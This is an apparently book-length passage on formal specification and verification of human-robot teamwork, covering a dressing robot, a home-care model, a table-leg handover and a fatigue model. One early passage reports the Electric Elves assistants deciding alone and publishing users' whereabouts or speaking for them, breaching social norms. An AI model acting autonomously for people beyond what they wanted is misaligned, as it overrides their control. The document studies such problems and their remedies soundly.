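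The assistants used STEAM to coordinate with each other. They treated a meeting as a joint activity in which the attendees should arrive at the same time, and if one assistant learned that this would not happen, it told the others. Coordination was weakest between each assistant and its user. The assistant often didn't know where the user was or what they intended, and the user might be busy, out of contact or unaware that there was a question. The assistant also couldn't tell whether anybody had read an email it had sent.

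In the first version, an assistant facing a decision chose once whether to make it alone or hand it to the user and wait. Scerri and colleagues write that this "failed dramatically". An assistant that waited for an answer that never came could not do its part in the meeting, and everyone else's plans depended on it, as the helicopter company had depended on the crashed scout. An assistant that went ahead alone to avoid the delay could make a poor decision with serious consequences for its user. Earlier research had mostly considered one person with one machine, where a slow reply delays only those two rather than a whole team.

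To fix this, the researchers had the assistants plan a sequence of moves in advance. An assistant might first try to decide by itself, then ask the other assistants to delay the meeting, try again, and finally hand the decision to its user. The delay inconveniences people but allows time for a better decision. To choose among such sequences, the assistants used a Markov decision process that weighed the risk of a wrong decision against the drawbacks of interrupting the user, delaying the meeting and leaving the team uncoordinated. The system made many thousands of decisions over several months, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. The assistants also no longer needed the user to respond, because the plan included the probability of getting no response.

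There were also problems that neither joint intentions nor SharedPlans address. *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective listed in the AI Incident Database, reports that the project set out to study coordination among software agents, and that questions of autonomy, privacy and office social norms came up unexpectedly. The program published people's whereabouts and spoke for them to their colleagues, which helps explain why these questions arose. The database files the case under personal assistants that failed to maintain social norms.

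Joint intention theory helps to explain why they did. The assistants had committed to one another through the protocol's requests and confirmations, but their users had not. The assistants therefore had a joint persistent goal about what people would do, which the people themselves did not necessarily share. A person whose assistant had promised their attendance might not have the goal of attending, and under the theory would then have no obligation to tell anyone that they weren't coming.

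Once the system was running, some users wanted some control over when their assistant could act alone. The researchers added safety constraints, which let a user forbid or require an assistant to take a particular action, regardless of what the decision process recommended. These constraints don't depend on assumptions about what the user believes or intends at the time.

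## A robot that helps a person dress: turning hazards into formal requirements

The theories behind the convoy and helicopter pilot examples are agent-based. KAOS is a well-developed goal-based method from requirements engineering. Dressing is a hard case for KAOS because getting a jacket onto someone depends on how both the robot and the person move.

In KAOS, a system includes people as well as software and devices, and a goal is something its agents should cooperate to achieve. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* calls a goal a requirement if it is assigned to a single software agent, and an expectation if it is assigned to a single agent outside the software, such as a person. Designers keep splitting goals until every part is a requirement or an expectation. They also record domain properties, which are facts that hold whatever the system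 does, such as the fact that an arm can't enter a closed sleeve.

A split is correct if the parts and the domain properties together imply the original goal, the parts are consistent, and every part is needed. Requirements and expectations play the same role in the proof, but engineers can build only the requirements into the machine. Software can't enforce what people do, van Lamsweerde notes in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), so the designer has to hope that norms, regulations or physical laws will ensure the expectations are met.

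### Dividing "the arm is in the sleeve"

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that guides a jacket sleeve along a person's left arm, past the wrist and elbow to the shoulder. The robot then holds the jacket open so that the person can put in the right arm, which is usually the less impaired one.

The right arm is easier to specify. Suppose, with invented times, that the arm should be in the sleeve within 50 seconds of a request. The designer can introduce a milestone, an intermediate state on the way to the goal:

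- Robot: within 20 seconds of the request, the sleeve is open at the person's side.
- Person: within 30 seconds of that, the arm is in the sleeve.

These two parts imply the goal, but the person can't take responsibility for the second one. If the robot pulls the sleeve away after five seconds, the person fails through no fault of their own. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2002), in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, allow a designer to assign a goal to an agent only if the agent can realise it using what it can observe and control. They prove that a goal fails this test only for one or more of five reasons:

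- The agent can't observe something the goal refers to.
- The agent can't control something the goal constrains.
- The agent would need to know the future.
- Outside conditions can make the goal impossible.
- The agent could postpone the goal forever without violating it at any particular moment.

The person's part fails for the fourth reason. The fifth is the problem with "eventually" in the handover formulas, and it is why the parts above have time limits. A better split adds a second duty for the robot:

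- Robot: within 20 seconds of the request, the sleeve is open at the person's side.
- Robot: the sleeve then stays open for 30 seconds, or until the arm is in.
- Person: by the time the sleeve has been open for 30 seconds, the arm is in.

The goal now follows. The sleeve is open by second 20, it stays open until second 50 unless the arm goes in sooner, and the person has put the arm in by second 50. If any of the three parts is missing, the proof fails.

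Letier and van Lamsweerde use a milestone in the same way for a hospital monitor that should bring a nurse to a patient with a dangerous pulse. Software can't control a nurse, so they divide the goal into two parts. The software raises an alarm, and they expect the nurse to respond to it.

### A part that needs both partners

The left arm is harder because whether it is in the sleeve depends on both the person, who moves the arm, and the robot, which moves the sleeve. KAOS allows only one agent to control any variable, and the standard advice is to split a shared variable. The designer can assign the arm's position to the person and the sleeve's position to the robot, but the goal requires keeping the two aligned, which neither can do alone. For example, when the sleeve reaches the elbow, the person may need to straighten the arm while the robot slows down and changes direction, each adjusting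 to the other.

One solution is to expect the person to keep their arm still in an agreed posture while the robot draws the sleeve along it. This division of responsibilities is correct, but it rules out good ways of dressing. Someone who pushes their arm forward violates the expectation even though the jacket goes on sooner, and someone with a tremor can't meet it.

Another option is to have the robot follow the arm. In KAOS this adds an accuracy goal, that the robot's estimate of the arm's position match its real position. Rafiq and colleagues' robot estimates the person's pose with a camera and updates its path as it moves. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier dressing project that required the system to track a limb through movements of up to 200 millimetres. With tracking, the expectation on the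 person weakens from "keeps still" to "moves no more than the robot can follow".

Accuracy goals can fail too. Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of an autopilot that should allow reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving along the runway, but can sense only whether the wheels are turning. On a wet runway the aircraft may aquaplane, moving while its wheels do not turn. A dressing robot has a similar problem when the sleeve hides the elbow from its camera.

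With either solution, the person and the robot no longer hold a joint goal. The person has no duty to say so if they give up, and the robot has no duty to tell the person if it loses track of the arm, unless the designer adds these duties separately. The definition of a joint persistent goal implied such duties for the convoy drivers, but in a goal-based specification the designer has to think of each one. Tambe's experience with the helicopters shows how easily people miss them until something goes wrong. Hazard analysis is a way to look for them beforehand.

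### Finding what can go wrong

In KAOS, an obstacle is a condition that makes a goal fail, and a hazard is an obstacle to a safety goal. To find obstacles, van Lamsweerde recommends asking what conditions a goal requires and then supposing that one of them is false. For example, a sleeve can't slide up the arm unless it is clear of the thumb, so a sleeve caught on the thumb is an obstacle.

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used two other techniques for a two-armed robot that helps people into a jacket or surgical gown. For the robot's errors, they drew a flowchart of its actions and asked what would happen if it skipped each step, did it when it shouldn't, did it too early or too late, or used a wrong value. They found 105 hazards this way. For the person's errors, they divided the task into stages and asked what the person might do wrong in each, which revealed another 41. For example, the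 person might lose their balance, get in the robot's way or change their mind. The lowest grade of hazard was annoyance, which they included partly because repeated failures could make users stop trusting the robot.

They also warn that an emergency stop, a common remedy for collisions, can hurt someone who is halfway into a garment. They assumed in their flowchart that the person would follow the dressing sequence. In KAOS terms this assumption is an expectation, and the listed user errors are ways it can fail.

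Rafiq and colleagues built responses less drastic than an emergency stop. To set force limits, they had an occupational therapist pull a sleeve onto seven healthy volunteers, who held their arms in postures typical of stroke patients. The robot treats forces up to 15 newtons as normal and forces between 15 and 35 newtons as a possible snag. Above 35 newtons, it pauses and asks the person, through a text chatbot, whether they want to free the garment, let the robot try, or stop. The limits reflect what the volunteers found comfortable, and the team expects to refine them for older people and stroke patients.

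The 2021 analysis lists 146 hazards, from which Taylor and colleagues later derived 146 requirements in ordinary English. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates these into formal requirements.

### Sorting requirements by who leads

Before the translation, Taylor and colleagues sorted the dressing requirements using the taxonomy of Mavridou and colleagues, whose sources include standards from NASA, the International Organization for Standardization and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Mavridou and colleagues excluded work that deals only with shared goals or joint intentions, the subject of the convoy and helicopter theories. Their taxonomy therefore reflects what engineers and regulators ask for, which may differ from what a theory of teamwork implies.

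The table gives the number of requirements in each of the taxonomy's six broad categories, for the original collection, the independent test collection and the dressing robot.

| Category | What it covers | Original | Test | Dressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Making data and status visible | 56 | 70 | 11 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and with how much autonomy | 59 | 62 | 10 |
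| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations, alerts and interfaces | 100 | 131 | 42 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and handling failures | 61 | 60 | 48 |
| Team performance monitoring | Tracking how the partners are doing | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What each partner can do, and the person's right to override | 76 | 104 | 34 |
| Total | | 361 | 448 | 146 |

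The taxonomy could not fully place 36 of the test requirements. Each fitted a broad category but no subcategory, in some cases because it concerned how a robot presents itself socially. The dressing requirements lean heavily towards safety, as expected of a list derived from hazards. Only one concerns performance monitoring, which is more surprising because the people most likely to need such a robot may tire or be in pain.

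Mavridou and colleagues also marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led, shared, or more than one of these. Robot safe modes are robot-led, and setting the level of automation is human-led. Handling a failure is all three, because the robot detects the failure, the person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. The snag procedure of Rafiq and colleagues can follow the same pattern. The robot detects the force and pauses, and if the person chooses to free the garment, the robot goes slack so that they can.

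The taxonomy has little on what people should do. One subcategory covers what the human should refrain from doing and how the system should help them. It holds 12 of the original 361 requirements and 17 of those in the test set. Five experts interviewed by Mavridou and colleagues noticed the imbalance. The experts wanted more on what the robot should know about its partner, and stressed that requirements shouldn't rely on people complying consistently. They also questioned the assumption that control runs mainly from person to robot, since a robot may sometimes need to guide someone or briefly take over.

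### From English to temporal logic

Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. An engineer writes each requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. A FRETISH sentence can specify when a requirement applies, what triggers it, with what probability it must hold and how soon. It must include a component, the word "shall" and a response.

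One of the English requirements asks the robot to take corrective action "in a timely manner" when such action is required. In FRETISH, with shortened variable names, this became

`Upon action_required Robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy action_applied`

Write c for "corrective action is required", a for "corrective action has been applied" and X for "at the next step". FRET's formula is then

G((¬c ∧ X c) ⇒ X F[0,30] a) ∧ (c ⇒ F[0,30] a)

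The first half requires a to hold within 30 seconds whenever c changes from false to true. The second half covers the case where c is true from the start. Because only a change triggers the deadline, a single corrective action satisfies the formula even if it doesn't meet the need. The robot has no deadline for a second attempt until the need goes away and returns.

The second example asks the robot to detect potential collisions with the user with a "high level of accuracy". The team wrote

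`Whenever collision_possible Robot shall with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected`

With p for "a collision is possible" and d for "the robot has detected it", FRET produced a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic:

P≥1 [G(p ⇒ P≥0.9 [d])]

This means that, with probability 1, whenever a collision is possible, the chance that the robot detects it is at least 90%. If each dressing session had ten possible collisions, and the robot detected each independently with probability 0.9, it would miss at least one in about 65% of sessions. Accuracy normally also means not raising false alarms, but the formula doesn't limit those, so a robot that reported a collision all the time would satisfy it.

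FRET makes an engineer notice that "timely" is vague, but it can't supply the number. The figures came from an expert who had run laboratory dressing experiments. In another requirement, "timely" became five ticks of the model's clock. "Immediately" means in the same tick as the trigger, which doesn't specify how quickly a real robot arm can stop.

Two researchers translated the requirements over ten weeks, including about ten hours settling ambiguities with the dressing expert. That expert and a FRET specialist checked every result. The team dropped none of the 146 English requirements and split those that contained several duties, but ended with 117 distinct formal requirements because some had the same formula. For example, one recommendation for when a user blocks the robot's path was to track the user, alert them at a boundary, "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The team split it into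 three requirements, the first of which, to pause and remind the user to keep still, was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing.

### What the formal versions revealed

Of the 117 requirements, 44 call for an immediate response and 38 call for one thing to happen before another, together making up 70% of the total. In four earlier FRET case studies, the most common timings were "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense for a machine that touches people, but one case study can't show that other kinds of teamwork have the same pattern.

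The ordering rules are weaker than they may seem. For example, one requires correct dressing before the task counts as complete. A robot can satisfy this rule by never declaring the task complete, so other requirements must ensure that the jacket goes on.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used FRET to check whether the requirements were realisable. In the safety category, the solver crashed on one group of related requirements and timed out on two. FRET found four groups unrealisable because they could be violated at the first moment. Three other categories had similar errors, which the team attributes to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state. For example, unless an assumption rules out the person being half inside the jacket when the robot starts, the check has to allow for it. The warehouse robot had the same problem with moving walls.

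The check also found a genuine conflict among three requirements. One requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. The other two require it to use more than one channel of communication before confirming when speech is incomplete or drowned out by background noise. If someone gives an ambiguous command in a noisy room, the robot can't do both. The proposed repair changes the first requirement so that the robot must use more than one channel before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. This change removes the original duty to confirm, because a robot that never confirms a command satisfies the new version. The team ran the check again but did not report the outcome.

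These checks have two further limits. FRET can't yet check realisability with probabilities, so it ignored the probabilities in the ten requirements that had them and treated a rule that must hold nine times in ten as one that must always hold. The team also checked each category separately, so they would have missed any conflict between categories. For instance, one requirement makes the robot adapt its path when the user moves, and another makes it pause when a collision threatens. These may well be compatible, but the check would not have compared them because they belong to different categories.

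### What the formulas leave out

Two requirements with different purposes ended up with the same formula. The first requires the robot to listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and the second requires it to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Under this formula, if the robot detects speech during the feedback, the feedback stops. A robot with its microphone off never detects speech, so it satisfies the formula even when it ignores a user who tells it to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore advise engineers to keep each formula linked to its English source and the hazard behind it, and not to merge requirements just because their formulas match.

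The other omission is any requirement on the user, at least among the requirements the paper prints in full. These all use the wording "Robot shall", and the paper gives no count of how many of the 117 bind the user. The user's behaviour appears in the printed requirements as a trigger or as the subject of a message. For example, the robot must remind the user not to move the garment while the robot is trying to detect it. KAOS would have split this into a requirement that the robot give the reminder and an expectation that the user follow it. The published formula contains only the requirement, so the robot meets its specification even if the user then moves the garment.

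Leaving out expectations of the person may be reasonable for a safety specification. The requirements are meant to make the robot respond well when something goes wrong, and a rule that the user "shall" keep still would be absurd for someone with a tremor. But without such expectations, nobody can prove from these requirements that the arm ends up in the sleeve. In the right-arm example, the goal didn't follow without the third part, which was the person's. Chakraborty and colleagues analysed only the requirements. A proof about the whole task would also need a model of how the person behaves.

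An expectation can be a record of what the designer assumed rather than a duty. The robot can then check whether the assumption still holds and respond if it doesn't, as Rafiq's robot does when it pauses and offers a choice. The expected action should also be one that the particular user can perform. The hazards listed by Delgado Bellamy and colleagues include a robot that asks for a movement the person can't make. *Personalized collaborative plans for robot-assisted dressing via optimization and simulation* presents a method that addresses this by planning actions for both the robot and the person, using a model of the individual's body and physical capabilities. A designer could take the expectations from such a plan, and the person should be physically able to meet them, though they might still choose not to.

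## Home care and a table-leg handover: modelling the person and the robot as agents

The dressing requirements lack a model of the person. One way to supply it is to describe the person, like the robot, as an agent with beliefs and rules of action. A model checker can then search everything the two might do together.

### People and robots in one language

Brahms is a language for models of this kind. Maarten Sierhuis devised it to describe how people work, and NASA's Ames Research Center developed it further. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues, in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*, explain its main parts:

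- Facts are true of the simulated world, while beliefs are what an individual agent takes to be true. The two can differ.
- A thoughtframe is a rule that changes an agent's beliefs. It takes no time.
- A workframe is a rule for doing something. It can start when its conditions match the agent's beliefs, and its activities usually take time.
- A detectable lets an agent notice a fact during a workframe. The agent then believes the fact and carries on, pauses or gives up the work, depending on the rule.

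The example is Alex, a student in a library, whose hunger starts at 15. Whenever the clock shows a later hour than Alex believes it to be, a thoughtframe corrects that belief and adds 3 to Alex's hunger. A workframe has Alex study for 3,000 seconds if the time is before 20:00 and hunger is below 20. After two hours, hunger is 21, so Alex can't start studying again. Other workframes then have Alex message a friend and walk to a restaurant.

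An agent carries out the highest-priority workframe available and chooses at random if there is a tie. If a higher-priority workframe becomes available, the agent suspends the current one and later resumes it where it stopped. The same rules apply to people and machines, which makes it easy to put both in one model, but it also means that boredom, confusion or stubbornness appear only if the designer writes rules for them.

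NASA used Brahms in operations as well as for simulation. Flight controllers at Mission Control sent files to and from the International Space Station. Researchers observed them, modelled their work in Brahms, and built the model into a software system that took over their routine tasks, about 80% of the workload. Every new release needed complete testing, but as the system grew there was no longer time to test every case. Stocker and colleagues give this as a reason to verify Brahms models.

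Teams of astronauts and robots were another reason to model people and robots as agents. *Formal verification of human-robot teamwork* (Bordini, Fisher and Sierhuis, 2009) proposed modelling such teams precisely enough to analyse their reliability before a mission. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists the approach in this two-page paper as translating Brahms into Jason, a language for programming agents, and then model checking. A typical requirement would be that an astronaut is never out of contact with the base.

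Brahms had no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what each part of the language does. Its only full definition was the program that ran the models. Stocker and colleagues wrote a formal semantics for it as a set of transition rules. Each rule takes an agent's current state, including its beliefs, its time and the workframe in progress, and gives the next state.

### A day at home with Bob

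*Verifying Brahms Human-Robot Teamwork Models* (Stocker, Dennis and colleagues, 2012) used these rules to translate Brahms models into PROMELA, the input language of the model checker Spin. Stocker's doctoral thesis, *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (2013), describes the translation and applies it to a home-care team. The translator turns each agent into a PROMELA process and adds a scheduler that keeps the shared clock. Stocker tested the translation, but did not prove it correct, by running the same scenarios in Brahms and PROMELA and comparing which beliefs changed and when. For the larger models, this was possible for only a handful of cases.

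The invented scenario covers 20 hours in the life of Bob, who has dementia. Bob watches television, gets hungry, asks for food and goes to the toilet. A mobile robot cooks, clears up and brings medicine. The house is an agent too, and keeps track of where Bob is, reminds him to flush and watches for fire. The team deals with Bob's medicine as follows:

1. At set times the robot puts the medicine on Bob's tray. It checks every hour whether Bob has taken it, and reminds him if not.
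2. After two reminders, the robot tells the house.
3. The house calls a human care worker.
4. The care worker finishes their current job, comes to the house and gives Bob the medicine. The model assumes that this always works.

The model represents Bob's forgetfulness as two workframes with the same conditions and priority. He flushes the toilet in one and forgets to in the other, and Brahms selects between them at random. The model also leaves open whether and when a fire breaks out. Most other behaviour follows fixed rules.

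Stocker wrote eleven properties in temporal logic, using the agents' beliefs and some facts. One concerns the robot's duty in a fire:

G ((alarm ∧ ¬out) ⇒ F alerted)

Here "alarm" means the house believes the alarm is sounding, "out" means Bob believes he has left, and "alerted" means the robot believes it has alerted him. Whenever the alarm sounds and Bob is still inside, the robot must eventually alert him. None of the three fire properties requires Bob to get out.

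Spin verified nine of the eleven properties, in times from 30 seconds to 14 minutes. The slowest to verify was that Bob gets food within an hour of asking for it. The formula "if Bob is on the toilet, it will eventually be flushed" is true even if Bob never goes, so Stocker included a separate formula to check that he does. Stocker made another property false on purpose, to make sure that the tool did not pass everything. It stated that the robot never reminds Bob and that Bob never takes his medicine, and Spin found a counterexample in seven minutes.

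The last property, that the care worker reaches Bob within two hours of the call, held only if the care worker's other duties took less than two hours. This result is useful because it replaces a vague dependence on a busy person with a condition that a care agency could check. It also shows how much the team's performance depends on something the robot can't influence.

A second scenario in the thesis shows how quickly a model becomes too large to check when people's behaviour can vary. It models a hospital ward with five patients, two nurses, a doctor, a robot and three software assistants that pass on messages. Stocker put one patient at risk of a heart attack and added moments at which the attack might or might not happen. The computer ran out of memory after three such moments. Real patients and nurses make far more than three choices in a day, and each open choice multiplies the histories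 that a model checker has to search.

Turning a patient in bed takes both a nurse and the robot, and Stocker calls it a joint goal. In the workframe, the nurse goes to the bed, tells the robot which patient needs turning, and waits. If the robot doesn't come in time, the nurse moves on without sending it a message. Two partners with a joint persistent goal would be obliged to send each other that message. Brahms can express this obligation, but the designer has to think of including it, as with the dressing requirements.

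### Passing a table leg

Spin returns a yes or a no, whereas a factory may want to know how often a handover will work. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied a robot called BERT 2 that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies that they are ready too, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then checks three conditions:

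- gaze: the person's head is turned towards the leg;
- pressure: the robot's fingers have shifted, which suggests that someone is taking the weight;
- location: the person's hand is on the leg.

It should let go only if all three hold. The team set two levels for the success rate, 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory. With P for probability, the factory requirement is

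P (F handed_over) ≥ 0.95

In the model, "handed over" means that the robot has released the leg. A person who then drops it still counts as a success.

Webster and colleagues checked this in three ways. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the probability from every path through a model. They also ran the robot's real control code in a simulator with a simulated hand and head. In the third check, ten volunteers each took the leg from the real robot ten times.

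The PRISM model has four modules for the person (decisions, gaze, pressure and hand location), four for the robot and its sensors, and one that keeps time. The modelled person can lose interest and leave the task, but the team set the probability of this to zero. They also assumed that the person always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly, because they wanted to study a typical user who knows the robot and intends to succeed. They guessed that each sensor would be right 95% of the time.

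The table gives the success rates in the order in which the team obtained them.

| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM model with guessed sensor rates | 99.999% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Volunteers with the real robot | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation after tuning | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| PRISM model after correction | 88.0% |

The first model would have passed the factory requirement, and the corrected one fails it. All five results pass the laboratory requirement.

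The gap between the first two rows came from the robot's grip. In the simulation, the leg sometimes fell while the robot was picking it up or carrying it, which the PRISM model didn't allow for. The real robot dropped the leg less often than the simulated one, three times in 100 trials of picking it up and carrying it. The team replaced the simulator's default values for weight, friction and motor strength with more realistic ones.

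The trials with people revealed other failures. Of the twelve failed handovers, the leg was dropped in two, the motion tracker lost the leg in three, and the robot did not register the person's pull in seven. The team traced these seven to people pulling more gently than usual. To reproduce them, the team lowered the weakest pull in the simulation from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error.

When the team put the measured sensor rates into the PRISM model, its answer hardly moved from 100%. The model let the robot take reading after reading for up to 100 seconds, and treated each reading as a fresh chance. If an attempt fails one time in ten, independently of the others, then five attempts in a row fail only once in 100,000. But the measured rates were failures per handover, not per reading, and someone who pulls too gently for one reading probably pulls too gently for the next. The team therefore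 allowed each sensor one result per handover. The chance that both the pressure and the location sensor get it right is then

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) ≈ 0.900

The denominators are 98 because two of the 100 handovers ended when the robot dropped the leg. Allowing for a 2% chance of a dropped leg gives 0.900 × 0.98 ≈ 0.882. The last correction came from the tuned simulation, where the robot's control program crashed once in 500 runs because its motion planner did not respond in time. Multiplying by 0.998 gives 0.880.

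Webster and colleagues argue that agreement among the three methods gives more confidence than any one alone. Looking for agreement was worthwhile, since it exposed the dropped legs, the mistaken retries and the crash. The agreement itself is weaker evidence, because the simulator and the PRISM model both ended up with rates taken from the same 100 trials and so were bound to come out near 88%. The final figures differ by only 0.2 percentage points, but 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, even if we treat the trials as independent.

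Success also varied between volunteers, with four succeeding all ten times and one only six times. Eight of the ten had worked or studied in robotics, and each had practised until they had three successes in a row. In the model, the seven missed pulls are sensor errors and the person always pulls correctly. The success rate could be much lower for people who pull weakly at first, as some did in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues.

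The team also checked seven other requirements. The table gives the results for six of them, as a probability for the PRISM model and as the number of cases passed for the others.

| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, keep hold | 100% | 53 of 53 | no cases |
| If the person is ready, hand over | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
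| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of the person, move the hand slower than 250 mm/s | not modelled | no cases | 90 of 90 |

The PRISM model has no distances or speeds, so it can't cover the last three. Adding distances and speeds would have made the model larger and perhaps impossible to check. Without them, the final version has 15,623 states, and once PRISM had built it, calculating the success rate took less than a tenth of a second, compared with more than a minute for one simulated handover.

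In the second row, the three groups of checks use the same sentence but test different things, because "ready" has a different meaning in each. In PRISM, it referred to what the person was actually doing. In the simulation, it meant that the sensors had reported the person as ready, so sensor errors could not count as violations. In the trials, an observer watched and judged whether the person was ready.

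### A patient who gets tired

Neither Bob nor the person in the handover model ever wears out. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot that leads a patient along a hospital corridor, and gave the patient a level of fatigue, F, between 0 and 1. They used hybrid automata, which move between a few distinct states such as "walking" and "resting" while other quantities change continuously according to equations. Starting from fully rested, fatigue after t seconds of walking is

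F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

and starting from exhausted, fatigue after t seconds of rest is

F(t) = e^(−μt)

The constants λ and μ set how quickly the patient tires and recovers. With both at 0.005, a rested patient reaches a fatigue level of 0.78 after five minutes of walking and 0.99 after fifteen, which the team treat as roughly full exhaustion. The robot has a battery that runs down and recharges, and it starts and stops at random times.

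The team asked how likely it is that the patient passes out within a given time while the robot is moving:

P (F (passed_out ∧ robot_moving)) within T seconds

In this formula F again means "eventually". Searching every behaviour of such a model is very hard because the quantities can take any value, so the team used statistical model checking, which runs the model many times at random and counts how often the event occurs. For a typical probability, around 400 runs give an estimate within about five percentage points, and more runs narrow the margin. This sampling may miss a rare event that Spin would find.

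The probability was negligible for the first five minutes and passed 90% after two hours. The modelled corridor has no end and the robot ignores how the patient is doing, so these figures don't predict how often a real robot guide would harm patients. They are still a good reason to change the robot. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that it should stop when the patient is too tired and wait until they have recovered. It could estimate fatigue from a wearable heart monitor or from the gap between them, since a patient who falls behind is probably struggling.

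In this version, the patient walks whenever the robot does and stops only when the robot stops or the patient passes out. Real patients also sit down or wander off. Lestingi's later doctoral thesis (2023) lets the person make haphazard decisions. *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, by Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues, goes further and models several types of human error, each with a likelihood that the designer can set to see how the chance of success changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mission needs the patient to follow five instructions and that the patient ignores each with probability 0.05. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the mission succeeds only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, and only 33% of the time if the probability is 0.2.

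These likelihoods need to be based on evidence. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, turn the verified models into code that can run on a robot, and later tools use recordings of such runs to learn an updated model of the person. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, compared their models' predictions with benchmark scenarios carried out by a real mobile robot in a physical environment. Such comparisons test a model only on staged scenarios. Hospitals would have to measure separately how often a confused patient on a ward ignores a robot.

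### What if Bob throws the pill away?

A proof about a human-robot team applies to the person only as modelled. Stocker acknowledges that no model is guaranteed to represent a human in any given situation. The aim is to verify the team's procedures on the assumption that people act rationally and do what is typical for the scenario. The home-care model shows how much the results can depend on that assumption.

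One of the properties that Spin verified concerns the house:

F (not_taken ⇒ house_knows)

In every possible run, at some point either Bob has taken medicine or the house believes that he hasn't. The robot's rule for checking the medicine, which Stocker prints in full, has a detectable called "takenMedicationC", which detects that Bob no longer has the medicine. In a model where Bob can get rid of a pill only by swallowing it, this is equivalent to detecting that he has taken it.

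Now add one action, so that Bob can also throw a pill away, and consider a run in which he does this with every dose:

1. The robot puts the pill on the tray, and Bob drops it in the bin.
2. The robot detects that Bob no longer has the pill. It stops checking and records the pill as taken.
3. It gives no further reminders, so it never reaches the point of telling the house.
4. The house doesn't call the care worker, and Bob goes without his medicine all day.

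Bob has never taken any medicine, and the house never believes that he hasn't, so the formula is false. The robot and the house have not changed. It is not unusual for someone with dementia to lose or discard a pill, but the model checker could not have found this run because it searches only the actions that somebody has written down.

One response is to claim less. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify what an agent decides given its beliefs, without modelling the world around it. Instead of proving that nothing bad ever happens, they prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens:

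G ¬bad becomes G B ¬bad

where B stands for "the agent believes". Their model checker feeds the agent every combination of perceptions it could receive, so the result doesn't depend on a theory of how people behave. For Bob's robot, a suitable property would be that it never gives up on a dose it believes Bob hasn't taken, unless it has told the house. That property survives the discarded pill, because the robot believes that Bob took it. This would help an investigator establish that the fault lay in the sensing and not in the decision, but it wouldn't get Bob his medicine. As Dennis and colleagues put it, the guarantees are about the system's decisions and not "its external effects".

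Webster and colleagues instead reply that checking by several methods exposes omissions. Their own study supports this, since nobody had thought of the dropped legs until they appeared in simulation. A home trial in which somebody counted the pills would probably reveal Bob's trick within weeks.

The reply works only if the methods don't all leave out the same thing. In the handover study, none of them tested what happens when the sensors report that an unready person is ready. The requirement that the robot keep hold if the person isn't ready never came up in the trials, because all ten volunteers had instructions to cooperate and were ready every time. PRISM calculated a 100% probability that the requirement would be met, but the model it checked had a person who always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly. The corrected model also assumes that the sensors never report readiness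 by mistake. The team based this on the absence of such errors in the trials, where they could not have occurred because everyone was ready. The simulation passed all 53 of its cases, but it took readiness from the sensors, so it could not have detected a false report.

Suppose someone pulls on the leg while looking away to talk to a colleague. The team originally guessed that the gaze sensor would wrongly register such a person as looking 5% of the time. If that guess is right and the other two sensors work at their measured rates, the robot lets go with probability 0.05 × 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.045, or about once in 22 times, and the requirement fails. The gaze sensor's true error rate may be higher or lower, and the team could measure it by asking volunteers to pull on the leg while looking elsewhere.

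## An evacuation robot: choosing a strategy when people may not comply

The models of Bob and of the table-leg handover were used to check robots whose rules were already written. In strategy synthesis, an algorithm generates the rules, so an assumption about people affects both what the robot does and what can be proved about it.

The warehouse robot that must never hit a wall is the simplest case, because its specification becomes realisable once the engineer adds the assumption that walls don't move. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that a person given the same instruction would use common sense to make that assumption. No equally convenient assumption holds for every person, as this one does for every wall.

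### Hostile, helpful or random

In an example from *Let's Collaborate* (Muvvala, Amorese and Lahijanian, 2022), a robot arm has to build an arch of blocks with a green one on top. It can build within a person's reach or on the far side of the table. Building on the far side takes 5 units of energy whatever the person does. Building within reach takes 1 unit if the person leaves the blocks alone and 7 if the person interferes.

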